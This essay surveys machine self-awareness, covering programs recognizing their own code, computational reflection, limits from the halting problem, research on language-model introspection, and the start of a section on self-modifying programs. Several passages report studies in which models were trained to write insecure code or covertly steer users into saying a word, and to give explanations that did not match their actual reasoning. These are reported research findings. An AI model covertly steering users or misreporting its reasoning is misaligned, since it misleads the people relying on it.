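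A program might have to experiment to find out which source code is its own. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues describe a simulated robot called Cogito that identifies its reflection by waving left and then right. It has a rule that any agent making the same movements at the same moments is its mirror image. When it sees a red mark on the reflection's head, it infers that the mark is on its own head and wipes it off. Similarly, a program could make a harmless change to one file, restart, and check whether its own behaviour had changed.

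It is less obvious what a program gains by concluding "this file is mine". *The roots of self-awareness*, by Anderson and Perlis, examines this with an imaginary robot, JP-B4, that is leaking oil. The robot has a rule that any leaking robot needs repair, and a routine that finds the leaking robot, grabs it and tows it to the repair shop. If JP-B4 comes to believe "I am leaking oil", it will search for a robot called "I" and report that it can't find one. Anderson and Perlis then change the routine so that JP-B4 drives itself to the shop whenever the leaking robot's name is "JP-B4". The robot now behaves sensibly, although its beliefs about itself never contain the word "I".

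They conclude that the word is neither necessary nor sufficient. What matters is that one of the robot's symbols is connected in the right way to the parts that produce its actions. This is less of a disagreement with Perry than it seems, because, as they note, he thought that "I" was essential for expressing certain thoughts, not for having them. (He still holds that some words are essential in this sense, as Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, explains.)

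Their account also suggests how to test for recognition. If a program finds a bug in a file that it recognizes as its own, it should expect its own answers to go wrong. If it only adds the bug to a list of facts about the file, it is like Perry seeing himself in the mirror without realizing who it is.

The test requires deciding what counts as the program. McCarthy remarks that a person's boundary is pretty clearly the skin, while the boundary of a computer system may be somewhat arbitrary. In a coding assistant, for example, a bug in the scaffold is a bug in the larger system, but the language model could reasonably treat it as a fault in its surroundings.

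### Robots that work out which of them can speak

A machine can also reach a conclusion about itself by reasoning from something it observes. The philosopher Luciano Floridi devised a test in which three robots each receive one of five pills. Three pills are harmless, and two make a robot unable to speak. A tester asks the robots which kind they received and accepts an answer only if it comes with a proof.

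Bringsjord and colleagues staged the test in 2015 with three small humanoid robots. They tapped sensors on the robots' heads instead of giving them pills, and secretly muted two of them. Each robot tried to prove that it had not received a dumbing pill, failed, and attempted to say "I don't know". Only one made a sound. It heard itself, recorded that it had spoken, and tried the proof again:

1. A robot that takes a dumbing pill can't speak afterwards.
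2. I spoke after I received my pill.
3. So I did not receive a dumbing pill.

The proof depends on the word "I" in the second line. A muted robot that heard the same voice could conclude only that some robot had spoken, and could infer nothing from that about its own pill.

In an earlier, simulated version, the researchers supplied the second line themselves, as a formula representing that the robot had heard its own voice. They acknowledge that a real robot would first have to conclude that the voice was its own or belonged to something that sounded very much like it. They don't explain how the physical robot ruled out the other two robots, which were the same model. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a machine can reason correctly from a fact about itself, but weak evidence that it can recognize such a fact without help.

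### A description that stays true

A program that has found its own file may still have a wrong description of itself. Python, for example, reads a program's file when the program starts, so editing the file afterwards doesn't change the running program. If the program then reads its file, it gets the code that will run after a restart, which differs from the code running now. A language model may likewise have learned facts about itself from its training data, but nothing corrects them if its developers later change the weights.

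In his thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed a programming language with the aim of building a system that reasons "effectively and consequentially" about its own inferences. His *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984) argues that such a system needs an account of itself, a causal connection between the account and the system, and a vantage point far enough away "to have itself in focus" but close enough to see the important details.

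Smith compares an account without this causal connection to a drunk's lecture on the evils of drink, given without realizing that it applies to him. But the drunk seems to lack recognition more than causal connection, so Smith's other example fits better. Someone capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. They need a description of what they were doing when it capsized, and a general description of themselves would be useless. Their conclusions must also change how they paddle when they get back in the water.

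Smith's language is called 3-Lisp. It is based on Lisp, in which programs have the same form as the data they work on, so one program can easily examine another. An interpreter is a program that carries out other programs step by step. In 3-Lisp, the interpreter is itself described in 3-Lisp, and a running program can have a piece of its own code carried out at the interpreter's level:

- The program reaches a point where it needs to examine itself, and the interpreter pauses the ordinary computation.
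- The code at the higher level receives a description of the environment, which gives the current value of each name, and of the continuation, which is everything the program has still to do.
- That code can read both descriptions, change them, and let the computation resume in its changed form.

A program that discovers an error deep inside a calculation can abandon the remaining steps and continue from an earlier point. In most languages, the language's designers have to build in this kind of escape, but a 3-Lisp programmer can write one.

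The higher level is also a program, so it has its own interpreter, which has another above it, and so on in an infinite tower. In *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes explains that a finite machine can run such a language without anyone building every level, because a second interpreter, written in a different language, behaves exactly as the tower would.

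Maes (1987) calls a system causally connected to something if a change in either produces a corresponding change in the other. For example, a program that steers a robot arm might store numbers for the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the numbers change, and if the program changes the numbers, the arm moves. A reflective system is causally connected to a representation of itself.

Maes distinguishes two ways to keep a system's description of itself accurate. In procedural reflection, which 3-Lisp uses, the description is the program that runs the system, so it always matches the system. But the same text then has to be clear enough to reason about and efficient enough to run, and these aims often conflict. In declarative reflection, the description consists of statements about the system, such as a limit on how long it may take. These are easier to reason about, but the interpreter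 has to find a way to make them true, and Maes considered it an open question how far such a system could be built.

The causal link from a program to its description matters more for awareness than the link from the description back to the program. A patient who watches her heartbeat on a monitor is aware of it even if she can't change it, but she wouldn't be if the monitor were replaying yesterday's recording. Similarly, a program that can read its current code but not alter it could be fully aware of that code. The link from description to program matters for acting on that awareness, particularly for self-modification.

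### Why no program can predict every program

Reflection of this kind is common and often very simple. Maes's examples include keeping performance statistics and printing each rule as a system applies it. A routine that prints the rules can have access to all of the code, treat it as its own system's code and keep up with every change, yet lack a grasp of the code because it works out nothing about what the rules will do.

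A program that tried to choose its next action by first running a complete copy of itself would never act, because the copy would also start by running a copy. To act, a program has to reason about its code in some other way, and any such method has limits.

In 1953, on a train to a conference, Turing gave the computer scientist Christopher Strachey a proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Strachey soon forgot the details and suspected the proof was long. In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, Strachey (1965) gave a proof that takes only a few lines.

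Suppose that T is a program that examines any program R and always answers correctly. T[R] is true if R stops when someone runs it, and false if R runs for ever. We can then write a program P that does the following:

```
if T[P] is true, loop for ever
otherwise, stop
```

P loops forever if T[P] is true and stops if T[P] is false, so either way T is wrong about whether P stops. Therefore no program T can be right about every program. The argument requires P to give T its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that P can.

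P is called a diagonal program. The same trick defeats predictions about behavior other than stopping. If someone claims to have a program that predicts whether any other program will print "yes", we can write one that gets this prediction about itself and then does the opposite.

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version in 1953. Rice's theorem is about behavioural properties, meaning those that depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The recursion theorem allows a short proof:

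1. Suppose that D is a program that always decides correctly whether a program has the property. Choose a program a that has it and a program b that lacks it.
2. Write a program e that obtains its own text and runs D on it. If D answers that e has the property, e goes on to behave exactly as b does. Otherwise, e behaves exactly as a does.
3. If D answers yes, e behaves like b and lacks the property. If D answers no, e behaves like a and has it. Either way D is wrong, so D can't exist.

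The theorem covers nearly everything a user would want to know about a program's answers, such as whether they are always correct. It doesn't cover facts about the program's text, such as its length, which a program can count. It also doesn't cover whether a program stops within a million steps, because another program can run it for that long and check.

### What a program can still work out

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but not correct conclusions about a particular program, including the one doing the reasoning. The one-line quine, for example, must stop, because it has two statements and no loops. A loop that starts from a positive whole number, subtracts one each time and ends at zero must also stop. Proofs about larger programs can combine many small arguments like these.

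A checking program can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering "don't know". If Strachey's T gave that answer about P, P would stop and T would not have made a mistake. Such a checker is useful if it gives a definite answer about most programs people actually write. Programmers can make checking easier, for instance by setting a maximum number of repetitions for every loop.

The halting problem concerns machines with unlimited storage. A computer with fixed storage and no outside input has a finite number of possible states, and once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats itself forever. A larger machine could therefore determine whether the smaller one ever stops. But Turing put the number of states of the 1950 Manchester computer at about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, so this method is impractical even for a machine with about 20 kilobytes of storage.

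A program's grasp of its own code is therefore a matter of degree. It might be able to prove that it always stops, estimate how long it will take, and find the inputs on which it makes mistakes, but not be able to answer other questions about itself. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, also limits how far it can prove its own proofs trustworthy. Awareness can't require complete foresight, because no general method provides it. It seems reasonable to require instead that a program can predict the effects of its code in the cases that matter for what it is doing.

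### Turing's answer to the mathematical objection

Some people have argued that such limits show human minds are superior to machines. Turing called this the mathematical objection and described how it would arise in the imitation game. The judge describes a machine and asks whether it will ever answer "Yes" to any question. If the described machine is related in a certain way to the machine being questioned, the machine being questioned will answer wrongly or never answer. The judge knows this in advance and so seems to know something the machine can't.

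Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free from such limits. He added that people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one. The judge has also beaten only one machine. Another might answer the same question correctly, and no judge could beat all machines at once.

These replies are persuasive. People can also face questions that they can't answer correctly but a bystander can. If you have to answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?", you will be wrong either way, though anyone listening can answer correctly once you have spoken. The difficulty arises because the question is about your own answer, whether or not your mind is a machine. The judge's question would also be useless in a real game, because the judge would need a complete description of the machine to ask it, and a human witness would have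 little hope of answering a question about billions of weights.

Machines can also prove theorems about the limits of machines, including the one the objection relies on. *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem* (Boyer and Moore, 1982) describes a program that proved the halting problem unsolvable for programs written in a form of Lisp. It needed a lot of help from Boyer and Moore, who suggested definitions and intermediate steps that led it to the proof.

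### Acting on the knowledge

A program that checks software for faults might examine its own code and correctly conclude that it will run out of memory if it opens a file larger than one gigabyte. It might then add this to its report, open a two-gigabyte file and crash. Such a program would have access to its code, recognize the code as its own, have an up-to-date description of it and understand what it would do, but it would not use what it had worked out.

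The program wouldn't have to rewrite itself to use the knowledge. It could refuse the file, split it into parts or ask for a computer with more memory. The condition also has to concern what a program can do, since someone can be well aware of a risk and still take it.

McCarthy was interested in self-knowledge mainly for such uses. He wanted a theorem-proving program to be able to observe that it was slow because it "keep[s] proving equivalent lemmas over and over". A supervising program could then restart it with a rule against the kind of sentence that had wasted its time. In another example, a machine knows that it will notice if its battery runs low. If its sensor is broken, it should know that it might not notice, which would give it a reason to check the battery some other way. McCarthy saw little use in a program being aware that it is aware, but thought knowledge of the form "if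 X happens, I will be aware of Y" would be very useful.

He also expected self-awareness to be more useful to programs that keep running, such as one that drives a car, than to programs that compute one answer and stop. This seems right, because a program that stops has little chance to use what it learns about itself.

### Whether such a program would be conscious

A program that met all five conditions would be self-aware, but it is a further question whether it would feel anything.

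On a functional view, self-awareness consists of what a system can observe about itself and what it can do as a result. McCarthy takes this approach to machines. He thinks that being aware that you are hot is much like being aware that the room is hot, and he doubts that self-observation requires any special mechanism. He says that self-awareness as a pure sensation, like the sensation of red, is "not at all what is needed for AI", though some philosophers may think of it that way. This is a claim about what engineers should build. It doesn't show that a machine with every useful kind of self-awareness would have feelings, which would follow only with the added premise that feelings consist entirely in such functions.

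In the paper about the robots, Bringsjord says that none of them is really self-conscious, because true self-consciousness requires felt experience, which "a mere machine" can't have. He calls them zombies, the philosophers' term for beings that behave as if they were conscious but feel nothing. He adds that some of his co-authors may disagree. The paper doesn't defend this view but refers readers to his other work, and it treats passing the test as an engineering problem that doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious.

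The five conditions all concern information and its use, so they don't settle which of these positions is right. A small program could meet them. It might have a thousand lines of code, keep an accurate description of them, prove that one routine is slow on long lists, and avoid using that routine on such lists. Few people would believe that this program feels anything. Someone who holds a functional view of consciousness doesn't have to believe it either, since consciousness might depend on other functions, such as perception or emotion. It would be hard to argue that knowing its own code makes the program conscious.

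### How people manage without their source code

People are conscious and self-aware but don't meet the first condition, access. If a person has anything like source code, it is presumably the detailed structure of the brain. McCarthy writes that we can observe our intentions but not the state of our brain "at a more basic level". Even if a neuroscientist gave you a complete map of your brain, you would have to take their word that it was yours, and you could hardly use it to decide what to do next.

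Access to one's source code is therefore not necessary for intelligence or for ordinary self-awareness. People know other kinds of things about themselves. McCarthy's examples include knowing that you can't speak Spanish, that you often have breakfast at a certain café, and that you intend to walk home unless somebody offers you a lift. An intention to retire to Florida can last for decades while the brain constantly changes. McCarthy suggests that robots should also have mental structures that last much longer than any detailed state of the machine.

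A language model cannot read its weights, so it lacks awareness of its source code, just as we lack awareness of ours. It might still know what it is good at, what it is trying to do, or which words in a conversation are its own.

### A test based on recognizing one's own words

*A Turing Test for Self-Awareness* (Witkowski, 2024), a preprint, proposes a test for the last of these abilities. A system's input comes either from the world or from the system's own earlier output. Witkowski calls a system self-aware if it can tell which is which, as a child does when it recognizes itself in a mirror. He distinguishes this from consciousness and free will.

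After a conversation with a language model, Witkowski asked it which speaker it had been. Messages are normally labelled as the user's or the system's, so a model could use the labels to answer correctly without recognizing anything. He therefore sometimes swapped the roles, so that he wrote the messages labelled as the AI's and the model wrote the user's. In other conversations, both speakers had human names.

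Witkowski tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and reports that neither could reliably identify which part it had played in a dialogue. In the eight trials he prints, the models were right three times, and they were often confident when they were wrong. GPT-3.5, for example, had written the lines of a bank customer called Anthony but put the probability that it had been Sarah, the helpful clerk, at 94%. The answers varied with how Witkowski put the question, regardless of which part the model had played. A model that he called "System" tended to choose whichever character gave more information. A model told that it was a subject in an experiment usually chose the user, and one told that it was a language model chose the system.

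Controlling for the labels strengthens the design, but the results are very limited. Eight selected trials can't give a reliable success rate, both models were far from the best available by 2026, and Witkowski calls the tests simple and preliminary.

The test also depends heavily on memory, which is a more basic problem. Witkowski argues that people would pass because they remember what they wrote. Castañeda's soldier might not recognize his own letters, but he could still feel hungry, know that he was the one who was hungry, and look for food. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks self-awareness. These language models had no separate record of which words they had produced, since their own words and Witkowski's reached them as the same kind of text.

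Passing would not be strong evidence either. A few lines of ordinary code could store every message a program sends and check each incoming message against the list. The program would make a mistake only if someone else sent an identical message. By Witkowski's definition it would be self-aware, though it would have no information about itself except the messages it had sent. A language model might also pass by recognizing its usual style, as a stranger could after reading enough of its output.

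Witkowski also claims that a system without self-awareness can't understand anything, because it can't see itself as the one for whom words have meaning. This seems too strong, since a baby who doesn't recognize itself in a mirror may already have learned that a bottle means milk.

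## What language models know about their own workings

LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights of 16 bits each, according to Neural Magic (2024), which released a compressed version of the model. Together they fill 810 gigabytes, and Notebookcheck gives the same figure for the graphics memory the full model needs. A context window (the text a model can take in at once) with room for a million tokens (words or parts of words) holds about four megabytes of English, so the weights are about 200,000 times too big to fit.

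A model with a context window large enough to hold all its weights would still learn very little from reading them. A weight of 0.0137 means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on the input and on billions of other weights. Researchers can download every weight of an open model, but they still have to run experiments to find out how it adds two numbers.

A model might know something about itself without introspecting. If someone asks what it is, it may correctly answer that it is a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the usual network design for these models). Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that it can say this without examining anything, because its developers trained it to. It has learned the fact, as a person learns their blood group. A model can also reread a conversation, see that its answers have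 been strange, and infer that somebody has jailbroken it, but anyone with the transcript could infer the same. Introspection, by contrast, is a true report about an internal state, caused by that state and not inferred from outside evidence.

Language models can imitate people's descriptions of introspection, so the wording of a model's answer can't show whether it came from introspection or imitation. Experimenters have to check the answer against what the model's network does, or create an internal state that the model couldn't have learned about from text and test whether the model can report it.

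### How a model explains a sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

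The explanation describes a correct way to do the sum, but the network did not use that method. The model probably learned to explain sums from people's explanations and separately learned to do them by predicting answers, which did not require it to follow the school method internally.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a stranger method in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and seem to add two numbers by combining their positions, much as one adds hours on a clock face. Asking the models how they add would not have revealed this method, which the researchers tested by intervening on the networks.

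Models can also be wrong about why they chose an answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment with multiple-choice questions, in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was the first option. The models began to favour the first option, but generally gave other reasons for their choices. In psychological experiments from the 1970s, people also confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. A plausible explanation from a model or a person is therefore very weak evidence of introspection.

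### Habits acquired in training

Models do better when asked what they tend to do. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can describe habits acquired through fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), even if none of the examples describes the habit. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles to safe payments, another to write code with security holes, and others to steer a conversation so that the user would say a word that the model itself had to avoid. They then asked the models about their habits.

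| Habit | Example of a question | Answers that described the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Similar questions | 56% |

The researchers got these figures by training only two lists of numbers in a single layer of the network. Training all the layers raised the results for "ring" and "spring" to 72% and 68% and made little difference to the others. The questions contained no examples of the models' behaviour, so the models could not have inferred their habits by rereading what they had done.

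It is less clear that the models were describing themselves. A model that has learned to favour risk might pick the word "risk" whenever it appears among the options, which would show the habit without reporting it. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that they could get nearly the same answers without fine-tuning, by adding one fixed pattern to the original model's internal activity. The patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and when a model was given the code pattern and asked about risk, it chose the risk-loving answer only about 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models may be adopting separate personas and may have no unified awareness of themselves.

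Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) offer another explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. The models' original training text may already have linked insecure code with people's admissions that their code was insecure. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem by fine-tuning models to give randomly chosen weights to different attributes when making decisions. The models could then state how much weight they gave each attribute. Training them to explain their decisions made their reports more accurate, even about other kinds of decisions.

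The models could not have learned about these preferences from any existing text, so they had learned something about themselves. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may have been drawing on stored self-knowledge rather than observing their decisions as they made them. Similarly, a person can know that they always order the cheapest wine without observing themselves choose it.

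### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

People have privileged access to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to go by your expression or what you say. If a model has privileged access to its states, it should report them more accurately than another model with the same outside evidence.

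In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues claimed to have found such an advantage. They fine-tuned models to predict facts about their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of the answer. Each model was better at predicting its own behaviour than another model trained on the same facts about it. However, a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then reading off the second character. That would give it an advantage over the other model without requiring it to observe its own thinking. The gap might also come from differences in what the two models learn easily.

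Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so the researchers could measure directly which of two nearly identical sentences a model gave a higher probability. They then used eight different prompts to ask the model about the sentences, for example which was the better English sentence. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

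A model's answers might match its own probabilities best only because no other model is as similar to it. The researchers therefore included models that differed only in the random numbers their training started from, and adjusted for how closely any two models' probabilities agreed. Their analysis covered 294 pairs of sentences, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed. After the adjustment, models had no advantage in reporting on themselves. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although all the models judged grammar better than chance. The researchers also found no advantage in a second experiment, about which of two words should come next in a text.

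Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better, but their result is strong evidence against the idea that the models they tested judge a sentence by accessing their own probabilities. Their study controls for similarity, which makes it a fairer test than Binder's, though it covers only knowledge of language.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a minimal definition of introspection: a model must accurately describe an internal state, and a causal process must link that state to the description. Their example is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. A model writes a sentence and correctly infers from how predictable or wild it is whether its temperature is low or high. They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence,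 which affected the report. They don't count a model's account of how it wrote a poem, because there is no sign that the account depends on the process it describes.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. As Singh and colleagues summarize it, a model's report must be more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same or less computation. To test the temperature example, Song and colleagues had models write factual, plain or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a computer game). According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, another model that saw the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well as the model that wrote it.

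The stricter standard is closer to what people ordinarily mean by introspection. Under the minimal standard, someone who discovered they were angry by listening to a recording of their own voice would be introspecting. The minimal standard still captures something important, because a report that doesn't depend on the state it describes can be right only by luck or prior learning. But temperature is a poor subject for introspection, because the software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities, and it affects the model only through the words chosen.

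A model can also use outside evidence to pass a test about states that really are internal. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences with labels they had calculated from its own internal activity, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. It may have done this without observing that activity. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words alone, and it predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did. When they made another set arbitrary, so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label.

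### Planting a concept in the network

Lindsey avoided the problem of outside evidence by changing the model's internal state himself. He worked with its activations, the temporary numbers a network calculates while it processes an input, and left its weights unchanged. For each of 50 words, he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. He then told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. On some trials, he added one of these patterns to its activations while it answered.

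A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it had noticed an injected thought, and named the right concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one trial that failed for this reason, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then reversed its answer.

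Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Lindsey ran several controls:

- Without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to notice one in 100 trials. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%.
- Injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they didn't simply make it more agreeable.
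- Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model noticed any of them, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100.
- In one version, Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. It therefore had no need to claim an injection in order to mention the concept, but it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

The 20% figure is for the best layer and injection strength Lindsey found. The model often missed weak injections, and strong ones could dominate its answer. An injection of "vegetables", for example, made it say that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. He also warns that models may invent the details they add, such as how an injected thought feels.

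Lindsey also tested whether a model can recognize its own words. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intentional if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the reply. Any reader of the transcript could see that "bread" was out of place, but the transcript was the same in both cases, so the change in Claude's answer must have come from its activations. This makes the experiment better evidence than Witkowski's dialogues, where style alone could reveal the answer.

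### Noticing that something is odd

Singh and colleagues doubt that a model must monitor its own activations to notice an injection. An injection puts the network into an unusual state, and the model might be reacting only to that. To test this, they added trials where they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain subject.

Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's basic result: they detected a fair number of injections and raised few false alarms. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. A further test let them choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither. Llama did little better than guessing and chose "altered activations" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma-3-27B, which had also largely reproduced the original result, failed this test too.

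The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey studied, because outsiders have no access to their activations. There is some evidence that Claude would do better, since in one of Lindsey's experiments it could copy a sentence correctly and also name a concept he had injected while it was reading the sentence. That shows some ability to keep text and injected concepts apart, although Claude didn't have to work out which kind of interference had occurred.

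Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score would not be enough, because a simple rule could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever the activity exceeded some threshold, without representing the activations as anything. They compare this missing representation to reflection in programming languages such as 3-Lisp. Lindsey's definition of introspection includes a similar requirement, and he says that his experiments support it only indirectly.

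A threshold can't explain how a model names the right concept, so it matters how well models can name it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open models could tell that something was wrong but often guessed the wrong concept, such as "apple". One version of Claude in Lindsey's study also favoured "apple" when it reported injections that had not happened. A correct guess of a common word is therefore weak evidence that the model has identified the concept.

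Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, obtained more encouraging results from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which was asked to detect concepts injected earlier in its context. It detected only 0.3% of them by default, but 39.9% when given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers carried 1.05 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, enough on average to narrow the candidates to four or five. The signs of detection were clearer in the middle of the network than in its final layers, which suggests that models may detect more than their answers show.

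In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injected concepts at a moderate rate, with no false alarms, across a variety of prompts. The models did best when they answered as the assistant character that developers create after the initial training, so this later training seems to bring out most of the ability. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that fine-tuning taught a model with only 7 billion parameters to name injected concepts, including some that were not used in training. The ability therefore looks more like a teachable skill than a sign of general self-awareness.

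Together, these studies make it hard to dismiss the injection results as luck or a habit of saying yes. Some models detect changes to their activations and can sometimes identify what the change was about. The evidence that they do so by representing their own states is much weaker.

### What a model is ready to put into words

If a model can report some of its states and not others, the two kinds should differ inside the network. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a possible difference in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, their method finds a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They average the effect over a thousand varied texts so that the pattern reflects a general readiness to use the token rather than its role in one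 sentence.

The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how small changes in activations affect the output. In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five, but along the way the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment, and most of the network's activity lies outside them. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still produce fluent text and make many automatic inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. Anthropic adds that the patterns play little part in recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness proposes for the brain, a shared store that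 makes a small amount of information available to many processes. The researchers take no position on whether the model feels anything.

This division might explain a model's false account of how it adds. The processes that estimate a sum and find its last digit could belong to the part of the network that the model can't put into words, so it describes the school method from its training data instead. The division might also explain why models fail to report their own probabilities for sentences. Both explanations are guesses, since the earlier experiments used other models and did not use the lens.

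A state that a model can put into words may not involve self-knowledge. If the lens shows that a model has detected a bug in some code, the model is ready to comment on the code, not on itself. The word "damn" is a better candidate for self-knowledge. It appeared when a model failed to suppress a thought that the researchers had told it not to have, and it looks like a reaction to that failure, although a single word can be interpreted in many ways.

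Another limit is that the method works best for concepts that fit into a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the workspace only approximately. The study received some outside scrutiny while it was in progress. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

### From activations to weights

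The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems fair. Models can often describe simple habits that fine-tuning has given them, though they may do so without observing their own workings. The best model Lindsey tested detected and named an injected concept about one time in five under the most favourable conditions. Models' explanations of how they reach their answers are much less trustworthy.

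These abilities fall far short of knowledge of the weights. An injected concept is a temporary pattern in the activations, and detecting it gives the model no information about the weights that process it. A model's report that it has a taste for risk does give some information about its weights, but only about their overall effect on one kind of choice, not about which weights produce that effect or how. These experiments don't give a model access to its source code, which is the first of the five conditions for being aware of that code.

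A model with the right tools could experiment on a file of its own weights, but it would be relying on outside evidence and would need all the methods that researchers need. If it instead tried to improve its arithmetic by trusting its own account of how it adds, it would look in its weights for a step that carries the 1. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least, uses a different method.

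## Rewriting one's own code on the strength of a proof

A program that rewrites itself needs some assurance that the new version will be better. Its account of how it works may be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers was, and a bad change could damage the part of the program that would have detected the mistake. A mathematical proof that the change is an improvement seems to be the safest assurance. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has such a proof. A theorem about what a system of logic can prove about its own proofs poses a problem for such designs.

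### What a program can change about itself

In self-modification, a program changes the code or weights that determine its own later behaviour. This differs from ordinary record-keeping, and changing the weights differs from changing the rule that adjusts them.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | A coding assistant adds a line to its notes | The running code and the weights |
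| Weights | A learning program adjusts its network after each example | The rule for adjusting the weights |
| The learning rule | A program replaces that rule with a faster one | Whatever carries out the replacement |

Adding to the notes is not self-modification, but the boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a note can affect what the assistant does next. In his 1950 paper, Turing imagined a machine with built-in rules of inference whose teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine stores the fact that the teacher said this, combines it with the stored statement that everything the teacher says is true, and starts its homework. The stored sentence works as an instruction, but the rules of inference do not change.

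Turing also described a "child machine" that learns from rewards and punishments. A reward makes it more likely to repeat what it has just done, and a punishment makes it less likely. The machine's habits change, but the effect of a reward doesn't. Training a language model is similar, since billions of weights change while the rule for adjusting them usually stays fixed. This training is self-modification only if the model carries it out itself, rather than developers doing it from outside.

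Turing thought a machine could acquire rules for using its other rules, and work some of them out itself. One of his examples is a rule against using a slower method if the machine has a proof that another is quicker. That rule would let a proof change how the machine reasons, which is the Gödel machine's principle on a small scale.

### How the rules can change

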